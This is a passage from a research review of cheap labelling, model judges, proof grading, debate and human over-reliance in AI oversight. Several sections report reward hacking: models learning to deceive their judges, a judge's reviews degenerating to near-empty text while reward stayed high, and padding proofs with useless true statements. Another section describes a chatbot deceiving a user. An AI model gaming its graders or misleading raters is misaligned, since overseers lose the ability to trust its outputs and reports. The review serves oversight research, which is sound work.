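This approach trains the strong model without expensive labels, but Mallen and Belrose found that including some worked better under a variety of realistic prices. They also tested a method from Burns and colleagues that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, but it gave little or no benefit.

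*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to improve on this by first checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly, in which case a weak label can only do harm. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size. If the same is true of human supervisors, weak supervision will help least with the models that are furthest ahead of them.

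### A model judge for every attempt

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge scores outputs in place of people. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how good that judge needs to be. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, which have rubrics but no automatic checker. Three frontier models then graded the trained models' answers, and the team averaged their scores.

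On a sample of the medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three, cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers graded, and Gemma 4 26B, an open model, cost $0.45. Grading a training run of about 96,000 attempts would therefore cost roughly $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Human grading at $200 per attempt would cost $19 million.

Averaged over the three subjects, the 8B model trained with the cheap judge, Gemma, scored one percentage point below the best result from any judge tested. Its improvement over no training was 95% of the improvement with the best judge. The factor-of-two bound doesn't rule out savings this large, because it applies to estimating a success rate, not to training a model.

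Using an even cheaper judge was not worth the savings. GPT oss 20B cost $0.08 per 1,000 answers, which would save about $35 over the whole run, but the model trained with it scored only 37% on the full set of medical questions. The model trained with Gemma scored 45%, and the one trained with Grok 4.20, a much stronger and more expensive judge, scored 46%.

Testing how often a candidate judge agreed with a frontier model identified some very bad judges, but it could also mislead. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 against the frontier judges. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, while the Qwen3 8B model that trained on its own judgements ended up worse than it started.

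One reason is that the training algorithm uses only relative scores. It makes eight attempts at each question, subtracts their average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. Adding ten points to every attempt therefore has no effect on training, but a judge that makes fewer mistakes could do a lot of harm if they all fall on one kind of bad answer. Plesner and colleagues didn't test which errors mattered, and they didn't repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

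A more serious problem is that the model may learn to exploit its judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to label about 164,000 examples and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others scored directly. On a fixed test set, the two types agreed with the strong model to a fairly similar degree.

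The two kinds of judge differed greatly when used for training. With the judges that scored directly, the team saw the same pattern as Ye and Benton, in which the judge's scores kept rising while those given by the strong model began to fall. With the reasoning judges, the strong model's scores rose too. But the team read the outputs and found that the trained models had learned to deceive judges instead of giving better answers. These outputs also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark.

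This weakens the case for the cheap judges. Plesner and colleagues also measured success with model judges, and they didn't test for exploitation. Using judges from three companies offers some protection. Rubrics with specific criteria may also help, since Liu and colleagues' judges gave a single overall score from 0 to 9. But the medical runs lasted only about 100 training steps, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200, and a judge that works well enough in a short run may fail in a longer one.

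Two experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts on medical criteria and found no errors. That is reassuring about ordinary answers, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a rare kind of answer that fools Opus.

### Paying only for chosen labels

A developer can also use cheap labels for most items and pay for true ones only where they matter most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on mathematics problems. When they didn't buy the correct answer to a problem, they trained the model as if its own most common answer were correct.

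Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and five give the answer 12 and three give 15. Training without the true answer rewards the five attempts that gave the majority answer, 12. If the correct answer is 15, this reinforces a wrong answer, and buying the true answer would make training reward the three correct attempts instead. If the correct answer is 20, buying the true answer would only stop training from rewarding 12, because the model has no correct attempt to learn from.

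Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by

‖A − Ã‖,

where A lists the training signals for the attempts under the true answer and Ã lists those under the most common answer. The measure is the length of the difference between the two lists. It is about 5.7 if the correct answer is 15, 2.8 if it is 20 and zero if it is 12.

Nobody can calculate this value before obtaining the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it from the spread of answers across the attempts, the lengths of the attempts and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the most common answer where it is probably right, obtains the true answer for the 20% of problems with the highest predicted value, and discards the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

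| True answers used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% of problems | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying a random 20% of the true answers was no better than buying none, because the wrong answers on the other 80% still harmed training. Even the simpler selection methods did better when they discarded every problem without a true answer. So extra cheap labels can be worse than none, and part of CARE's success comes from discarding problems. With 40% of the true answers, CARE matched full labelling on the smallest model.

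The saving would be harder to get for proofs and other work that people must judge. No single label would let a program score all eight attempts, and an argument has no "most common answer" to use in place of a label.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returned to comparisons between two responses. The standard method collects all the comparisons on responses from the untrained model, fits a reward model to them and then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both models after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the results the standard method achieved with 200,000.

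Frequent updates can make the model suddenly get worse after a while. To prevent this, the team added a small positive constant to every training signal, which reinforces each response slightly more or penalizes it slightly less. They also predict that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion, but this is an extrapolation. A model trained on real human preferences simulated all the choices, so no people made the comparisons.

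The saving would come with a long wait if the graders were slow. Twenty thousand comparisons in batches of 64 take about 310 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next begins. If graders returned one batch a day, training would take about ten months. With the standard method, enough graders could judge all 200,000 comparisons at once.

### Do better models favour fewer, costlier labels?

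Shlegeris conjectures that far fewer, more expensive labels may be best. This depends on large models needing fewer examples to learn a task. If 100 labels are enough, a developer can spend 100 times as much on each one as a developer with the same budget who needs 10,000.

Mallen and Belrose found some support for this. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's existing knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples. They call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may have already tuned GPT-4o-mini for such questions.

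It is even weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. A score for a long attempt only measures how good the attempt was, so the model has to find a better one itself, whereas a label on a yes-or-no question gives it the right answer. Mallen and Belrose say their experiments leave out the difficulty of this kind of exploration.

Current reinforcement learning uses many scores. The medical runs each scored about 96,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues' longest runs needed at least 1.2 million scores, or nearly 10 million if the batch size of 1,024 refers to prompts rather than attempts. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the model. Shlegeris counts rewards as labels, so developers are currently doing the opposite of what he suggests.

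However, people can make fewer, more careful judgements even while the number of scores grows. The medical training set had 3,600 questions, each with one rubric, and a judge could use each rubric to score about 27 attempts in a run. An expert who spends an extra hour on a rubric therefore improves about 27 scores. The conjecture looks much more plausible in this form, provided that the judge applies the rubric correctly and the model doesn't learn to exploit it.

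Model size may also affect how much damage bad labels do. Training with one of the weakest judges that Plesner and colleagues tested left the 1.7B model well below its starting score on hard medical questions, while the 8B model still improved slightly. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* similarly found that larger strong models gained more from weak supervision. If this holds generally, larger models would make cheap labels more useful too, which would count against the conjecture.

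In mathematics, by contrast, training on the model's own most common answers achieved 70% of the improvement from full labelling for the 1.7B model but only 58% for the 8B model. A larger model may be better at ignoring mistakes in labels from another source, but not in labels it produced itself.

A direct test would train models of several sizes by reinforcement learning and vary how a fixed budget is divided between many cheap labels and a few expensive ones. None of these experiments did that. At $200 per grading, $1 million buys 5,000 gradings, and even the small medical runs used 19 times as many scores. If the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues found carried over to tasks with $200 gradings, grading every attempt by hand would still cost about twice that budget.

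## Experiments: grading steps, rubrics and proofs

A developer that can't afford to have people grade every attempt can instead get more information from each grading. A model learns nothing from pass-or-fail scores on a task it always fails. For example, if a model makes eight attempts at a hard proof and all are wrong, they all score 0, and the model doesn't change because training depends on differences between scores.

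Suppose a grader gives half credit to two of the eight attempts. The training rule in the medical experiments would give those two a signal of +1.7 and the other six −0.6, so the model could improve before it had solved anything. But the rule would give two perfect proofs the same +1.7, so when a group contains nothing better, it reinforces a half-right attempt as strongly as a correct one.

### Step labels on problems with known answers

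*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with outcome labels on school-level word problems. A program could produce the outcome labels without people by comparing the final numbers. For the step labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in a model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it was wrong, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. All earlier steps counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect, so a single mark labelled the whole solution. After discarding about a fifth of the data as unreliable, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

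The two kinds of label led to almost the same number of wrong answers. The team used reward models to choose among 96 attempts by a model that had learned from human-written solutions. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with step labels and 14.8% with outcome labels.

They also looked for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. A model trained on outcomes alone reasoned wrongly in 12.4% of its correct solutions, compared with 3.8% for one trained on human-written solutions and step labels. Most of the improvement seems to come from the human-written solutions. Among models trained on them, the rate was 4.4% with an outcome-trained reward model and 3.5% with a step-trained one. The team checked only 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% could easily be chance.

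Oddly, the outcome-trained reward model agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect. It trains a model to reason about the steps of a solution and then predict whether the solution is correct. Reasoning that judges the steps accurately leads to more correct predictions, so training reinforces it without any step labels. The method still needs a correct verdict on each whole solution, which for a proof usually has to come from a grader.

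Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 80 times as many step labels, on harder problems from the MATH benchmark, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test, and the researchers kept testing them with hidden questions as they worked.

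At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from one they approved. This is close to the step-by-step search in the theory, and it ran into dead ends, where solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. After about 5% of the labels, the team switched to complete solutions, and labellers stopped at the first bad step. Stopping there means that labelling steps takes little more work than judging the whole solution right or wrong, because a grader without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway before rejecting a solution.

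The team also selected which solutions to label, choosing those that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each, so the labels were likely to be useful for training. The team repeated this ten times, retraining the reward model after each round.

The finished reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it selected a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome-trained model was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so the comparison between the two reward models wasn't controlled.

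For a controlled test, Lightman and colleagues replaced human labellers with their largest reward model and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Choosing which solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful as picking solutions at random, an estimate that comes from fitted lines. Retraining the model that chose the solutions brought no further gain in these tests. If the factor of 2.6 held for human labellers, which no one has measured, matching PRM800K with randomly chosen solutions would have taken about 2.1 million labels.

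The selection method also relied on the answer key to identify convincing but wrong solutions. Proofs have no such key, so someone must read the convincing attempts to find out which are wrong.

### Training a judge to find faults in proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model judge to grade proofs without an answer key or a reference solution. A model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503 contest questions, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The judge learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. Its reward was

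1 − |judge's score − expert's score|.

This reward has a loophole, because a judge that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even when the faults it lists are imaginary. So the mathematicians also graded a set of the judge's reports, and the team used those grades to train a second judge, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. From then on, the team multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's mark.

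The average quality of the reports, as scored by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The first judge had been trained to get high scores from the second, so some of the rise may come from reports that score higher without being better.

Next, the team trained a model to write proofs, using the first judge's scores as rewards. The model also had to assess its own proof, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof could receive 0.24 if it correctly explained why the proof failed, but received nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect.

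As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. The team first gave them several of the judge's reports as a guide to each proof, and later automated the labelling:

1. The judge examines a new proof many times independently.
2. The second judge checks each report of a fault several times, and a majority decides whether the report is valid.
3. If enough valid reports give the proof the lowest score that any report gave it, that score becomes the label.
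4. If none of the reported faults proves valid, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert, or the team discards it.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. The paper's only evidence that this was safe is one sentence reporting that quality checks found good agreement with experts. The paper doesn't give the number of proofs checked or the agreement rate, so readers can't estimate how many labels were wrong or whether the errors were concentrated in the hardest proofs.

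Repeated checks work well on flaws that the judge sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw only 5% of the time, 64 independent reports would all miss it about 4% of the time. But if the judge never detects a certain kind of flaw, every proof with that flaw gets a score of 1. The next judge then learns to accept the flaw, and only an outside check would reveal the problem.

On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports on each, or 4,096 reports before it revised anything. Mathematicians graded the final proofs that scored highest. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These grades are stronger evidence than the sentence about quality checks, because people judged the proofs themselves. But they support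 the automatic labels only indirectly, since a system can learn a lot from labels that contain some errors.

### Auditing labels in batches

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their human checks in much more detail. They divided their proofs into *slices* with the same source of problems, writing model and kind of prompt, so the proofs in a slice were likely to contain similar mistakes. Three models made five judgements of each proof, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed.

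People then audited a sample from each slice in three rounds, raising the share of proofs checked to about 0.5%, then 1%, then 2.5%. To pass, the models' labels had to match the human labels at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time in the three rounds respectively. The team discarded any slice that failed a round. If a slice passed all three, they generated the rest of it and kept the models' labels. They audited 30 slices and accepted 18, with average agreement of 94.3%.

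To estimate how much time this saved, Yang and colleagues timed undergraduates who graded 864 competition proofs by hand. Two students graded each proof and a third settled disagreements. This took about 90 hours, or just over six minutes per proof. Assuming graders could work twice as fast, the team estimated that grading all 20,904 training examples would take at least 1,200 hours. The audits took less than 100 hours, so they claim a more than twelvefold saving.

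The twelvefold saving is slightly miscalculated. At the assumed rate, grading the full set would take about 1,045 hours, which makes the saving about tenfold. More than a quarter of the set also needed little or no new grading, because it consisted of reference solutions, student work that coaches had already marked, and deliberately worthless proofs. Grading only the 15,076 model-written proofs would take about 750 hours, which lowers the saving to seven or eight times. But at the measured rate, with two students grading each proof, those proofs would take about 1,570 hours, which raises the saving to sixteen times. The saving is large under all of these assumptions, but twelvefold is only a rough estimate.

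An accepted slice can still contain many errors. A slice that only just passed the last round might have a true agreement rate as low as 79%, according to the team's confidence bound. Requiring all five judgements to agree also removes the proofs that are hardest for models to judge, which are probably the ones a new judge would learn most from.

Even so, training on the labels made the judges more accurate. On 238 proofs that two people had graded independently, including some on which the models had disagreed, the accuracy of a judge with 32 billion parameters rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. A judge with 8 billion parameters improved from 71.6% to 76.8%.

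### Sending the uncertain proofs to experts

The opposite approach is to have experts read the proofs that models disagree about. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, did this with undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. A model judged each proof several times, and the team measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the verdicts. If p is the share of runs that accept the proof, the entropy is

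−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight runs, an even split gives the maximum entropy of 1, a seven-to-one split gives 0.54, and a unanimous verdict gives 0. Proofs with high entropy went to people with doctoral-level training.

These experts read each proof to the end, unlike the labellers of PRM800K. Kong and colleagues argue that the first error in a long proof is often a slip that is easy to repair, while the error that invalidates the argument comes later. The experts therefore separated fatal errors from repairable ones, explained their verdicts and suggested corrections. This takes longer per proof, but the team also used the corrections to produce more data. They gave them to the models that had written the flawed proofs and had stronger models check the repaired versions, which added about 1,200 correct proofs to the roughly 2,000 expert annotations.

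The explanations also allowed a test of whether judges reject proofs for the right reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the rate fell to 55.1% when only rejections whose reasons matched the experts' analysis were counted. The average fall across 11 models was 12.3 percentage points. Another model compared the judges' reasons with the experts', and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. This was much easier than grading the proof because the model was given the expert's analysis.

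Since the team chose proofs that were difficult to judge, the same models would probably do better on an ordinary set of proofs. The selection also misses proofs on which every run makes the same mistake, because the entropy is then zero and no expert sees them. Random audits like those of Yang and colleagues can find such cases, but graders then spend much of their time on proofs that the models had already judged correctly. A developer could combine the two methods by sending experts all the uncertain proofs and a small random sample of the rest.

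For its own automatic grading, the team ran its trained judge eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run did. This rule suits a developer who would rather reject some valid proofs than accept flawed ones. If the runs were independent and each wrongly accepted a flawed proof half the time, only 0.4% of such proofs would pass all eight. But a valid proof that each run accepted 95% of the time would pass all eight 66% of the time.

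### Step labels from a proof checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, an automatic checker for proofs in a formal language, to produce 152,005 step labels without human annotation. A model wrote each proof in ordinary sentences, each paired with the matching step in Lean's language. It got no feedback from Lean while it wrote, so its mistakes stayed in the proof. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect.

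A formal step can fail even when the mathematics is right, for instance because the model got the syntax wrong. A second model therefore read Lean's error message, tried once to repair the syntax and classified any remaining failure. The team discarded proofs whose first failure seemed to lie only in the formal version. This left 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 were incorrect.

Claude Opus 5 checked samples of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of 52 "correct" labels and found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 probably belonged to the groups that the team then discarded. But in each of the two largest remaining groups, it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong to be correct and justified. If that rate held for all the remaining groups, about 1,850 of the proofs labelled incorrect would have a wrong label on the first failing step. Claude may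 have missed some real errors, since it was a model too, and no person checked its disagreements with the labels.

Judges trained on these labels still did well. The team trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on either the Lean labels or PRM800K, for the same number of updates. The table gives scores on five tests of judging, each with its own accuracy measure.

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
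|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (from the same source as the Lean labels) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

This doesn't show that Lean labels are better than human ones. The human labels in PRM800K cover short solutions with a final answer, while the Lean labels cover proofs. The human labels gave better results on ProcessBench, which also consists of short solutions. A fair comparison would use both kinds of label on the same proofs. The gain was also modest when the judge chose the best of 16 Olympiad proofs. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

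Part of the evidence still came from people. IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs, and without tests like it the team could have checked its judge only against Lean and other models. The method also needs a formal version of each theorem and each step. Most research plans and medical advice have no formal version, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that test suites and scientific simulators could play a similar role for parts of other tasks.

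### Rubrics and stored critiques

Developers usually use a rubric to divide the credit for work that no checker can test. Someone has to decide what each requirement is worth, but a model judge can then apply the rubric to many attempts, as in the medical experiments. This works only when the same tasks are repeated, because a new task needs a new rubric.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to derive rubrics for new tasks from existing human critiques. They had 60,000 pairs of answers, each with the better answer labeled, and for 12,000 of these pairs people had also written a critique explaining the choice. A language model turned each critique into a list of key points, and the team trained a second model to write such lists for the pairs without critiques. They then used the lists to train a judge that compares two answers, writes its own critique and picks the better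 one.

Another model checks the judge's critique against the list. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

2m/(2m + u + 2e).

With five key points, a critique that gets three right and omits two scores 0.75. If it gets three right, omits one and misstates one, it scores 0.67. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does.

Most of the benefit came from extending the key points to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. A judge based on Gemma3-12B, an open model, averaged 67.4% on seven benchmarks when the team trained it only on which answer was better. The average was the same when they used key points on just the 12,000 critiqued pairs, but rose to 70.3% when they used them on all 60,000. The model that writes the key points also had to keep learning, since freezing it after its first training on the human critiques lowered the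 average to 66.7%.

Paul Christiano had objected that scores become useless once the system changes and gives new answers. A critique may stay useful longer because it records why an answer was good. But people directly set the standard only for those 12,000 pairs, and models did the rest, including converting the critiques into key points. Li and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5.5, to measure how good the lists were. If the human critics had overlooked some quality that matters on other tasks, nothing in the method would add it.

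### Earning the credit without doing better work

Partial credit gives a model more ways to earn reward, and some of them don't involve better work. Yang and colleagues saw this while training their proof judge, which they rewarded only for the right verdict. A random guess is right half the time. Early in training, the judge's acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, because a rejection has to explain an error. Under one standard way of weighting the training signal, which favours short responses, the judge's reviews shrank until some were almost empty, while its reward still looked good. Another standard weighting made the reviews longer and more repetitive.

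The remedy combined the two weightings with a model that detected signs of trouble, such as repetition or an abrupt verdict. A review with such signs received no reward, even if its verdict was right. The model flagged between 0.6% and 2% of reviews in one stretch of training. A manual check found it about 96% accurate on both sound and malformed reviews. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the low flag rate, since a 4% error rate on sound reviews alone would produce more flags. Still, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

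*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a judge trained on imperfect step labels has systematic flaws, and that a model trained directly on its scores can still exploit them without reasoning any better. For example, a judge that approves every true statement would reward a model for padding its proof with true but useless ones. To try to account for this, the PRM800K instructions distinguished steps that make progress from those that are merely correct.

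Several teams design the reward so that the easiest tricks don't earn a high reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues multiply a judge's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect steps. When a proof contains both, a judge that gives every step the same label gets a product of zero. Li and colleagues give credit for key points only when the judge has also picked the better answer, so a critique that covers the key points can't make up for a wrong choice. When all of the judge's attempts at a pair of answers are wrong, the system shows it which key points it missed and lets it try again, without revealing which answer was better.

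These rules need a trustworthy verdict on the whole, such as Lean's result or a known preference, and that verdict is hard to get on open-ended work. The rules also guard only against tricks that their designers thought of. Li and colleagues did use their judge to train another model, which improved on three benchmarks by more than models trained with the rival judges. But a model scored at least one of the benchmarks, and the run lasted only 100 steps, far fewer than the longest runs in which Liu and colleagues found deceptive answers by reading the outputs.

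Reading outputs alone may be too slow to catch a failing run. In the failed runs that Yang and colleagues inspected, the judge's reviews often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps of the first odd phrases.

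## Experiments: people who grade with a model's help

Besides choosing which work people grade, a developer can give them a model that finds sources, points out faults or argues for an answer. Whether this saves grading time depends on two things:

correct judgements per hour = judgements per hour × share that are correct.

A model's help can make a grader more accurate and still reduce the total amount of useful grading she does if it slows her down. Researchers have measured accuracy much more carefully than the time grading takes.

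### Sandwiching

A trial needs tasks whose answers are known, but not to the graders. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from experts, and they stop when they think they have succeeded. Experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading medical literature.

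Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with published answers in place of experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, and five others answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each story question had a five-minute limit, which is too short to read the story. The participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter language model. They then answered another 100 questions without it.

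| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people alone. However, the team left out one of the five participants on each task, because even without help that person did far better than the others. Leaving them out fits the design, in which participants should know less than the model, but it also removes people whom the model might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Supervisors of a system that knows more than anyone else wouldn't get that feedback.

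The model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote was at the top of the confidence scale, which counted as 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Critiques and debate

Other early trials gave the model a narrower task. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models write critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe the CriticGPT results as mixed. The critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Finding more real faults also meant inventing more false ones. A grader has to check each invented fault, which takes time even if she isn't fooled.

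Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges. Jain and colleagues conclude from these and similar trials that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, but helps little otherwise. Trials with model judges can't show whether debate saves human time, since no person does the judging.

The strength of the evidence for debate depends on what debate is compared with. Many trials use *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time, so it is fairly easy to outperform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a harder comparison, called open consultancy, in which people consult a strong model, much as Bowman's participants did. Across two studies, the groups with extra assistance did no better overall than those using open consultancy. As of July 2025, the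 paper's authors knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

More recent debate trials are encouraging but limited. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The trial was probably small, since those percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. It compared the judges' answers with their own earlier ones, not with answers given with another kind of help. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that result is 1.0, which is no evidence of one.

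Weaker models didn't correct their judgements the way people did, which makes them doubtful substitutes for people. But models did better than people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly, while models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly. A model judge can therefore do better or worse than the people it replaces, and a developer would have to test people to find out which.

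### Accepting the model's mistakes

A grader *over-relies* on a model when she accepts a wrong answer that she would have rejected on her own. Jain and colleagues measured this by asking people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters could search the web. An AI assistant had also searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. The team showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 72 people.

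The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| Help shown | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was right | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

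The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed the assistant whether it was right or wrong, so overall they did not do better than unaided raters by a statistically significant margin. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Showing raters two opposing outputs, as in a one-round debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of the unaided group. This was a weak version of debate, because the team hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as with the next-longest kind of help.

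Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that people over-rely on newer models too. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. For others, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people judged each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

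Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Out of 1,000 questions like those in the experiment, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. People would answer about 127 of those correctly without help, but about 71 after seeing Sonnet's suggestions.

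In one example, a chatbot told a user that people in the user's demographic were less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's top suggestion was that the message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions agreed, although the correct answer was also on their list. Across the deception questions where Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

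Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to conditions, so differences between the raters may explain part of the fall. The assistants also had no web search, which probably contributed to a 26-point drop in accuracy on one set of factual questions. Still, Jain and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in raters who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar kind of help on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, less than one question behind on a 122-question test. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they mostly adopted the model's correct suggestions and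 rarely caught its mistakes.

In 2022, people with a model's help beat the model alone by about ten points. These trials didn't repeat that result, and they don't show why, because both the tasks and the newer models' mistakes were different from those in 2022.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Hiding the assistant's verdict was the most successful remedy. But when Jain and colleagues repeated the trial with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

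Jain and colleagues repeatedly warned raters that the assistant could be misleading and offered some of them double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but raters who saw its verdicts still over-relied on them. Shi and colleagues shuffled Sonnet's candidates and hid its confidence, and people still tended to choose Sonnet's top answer.

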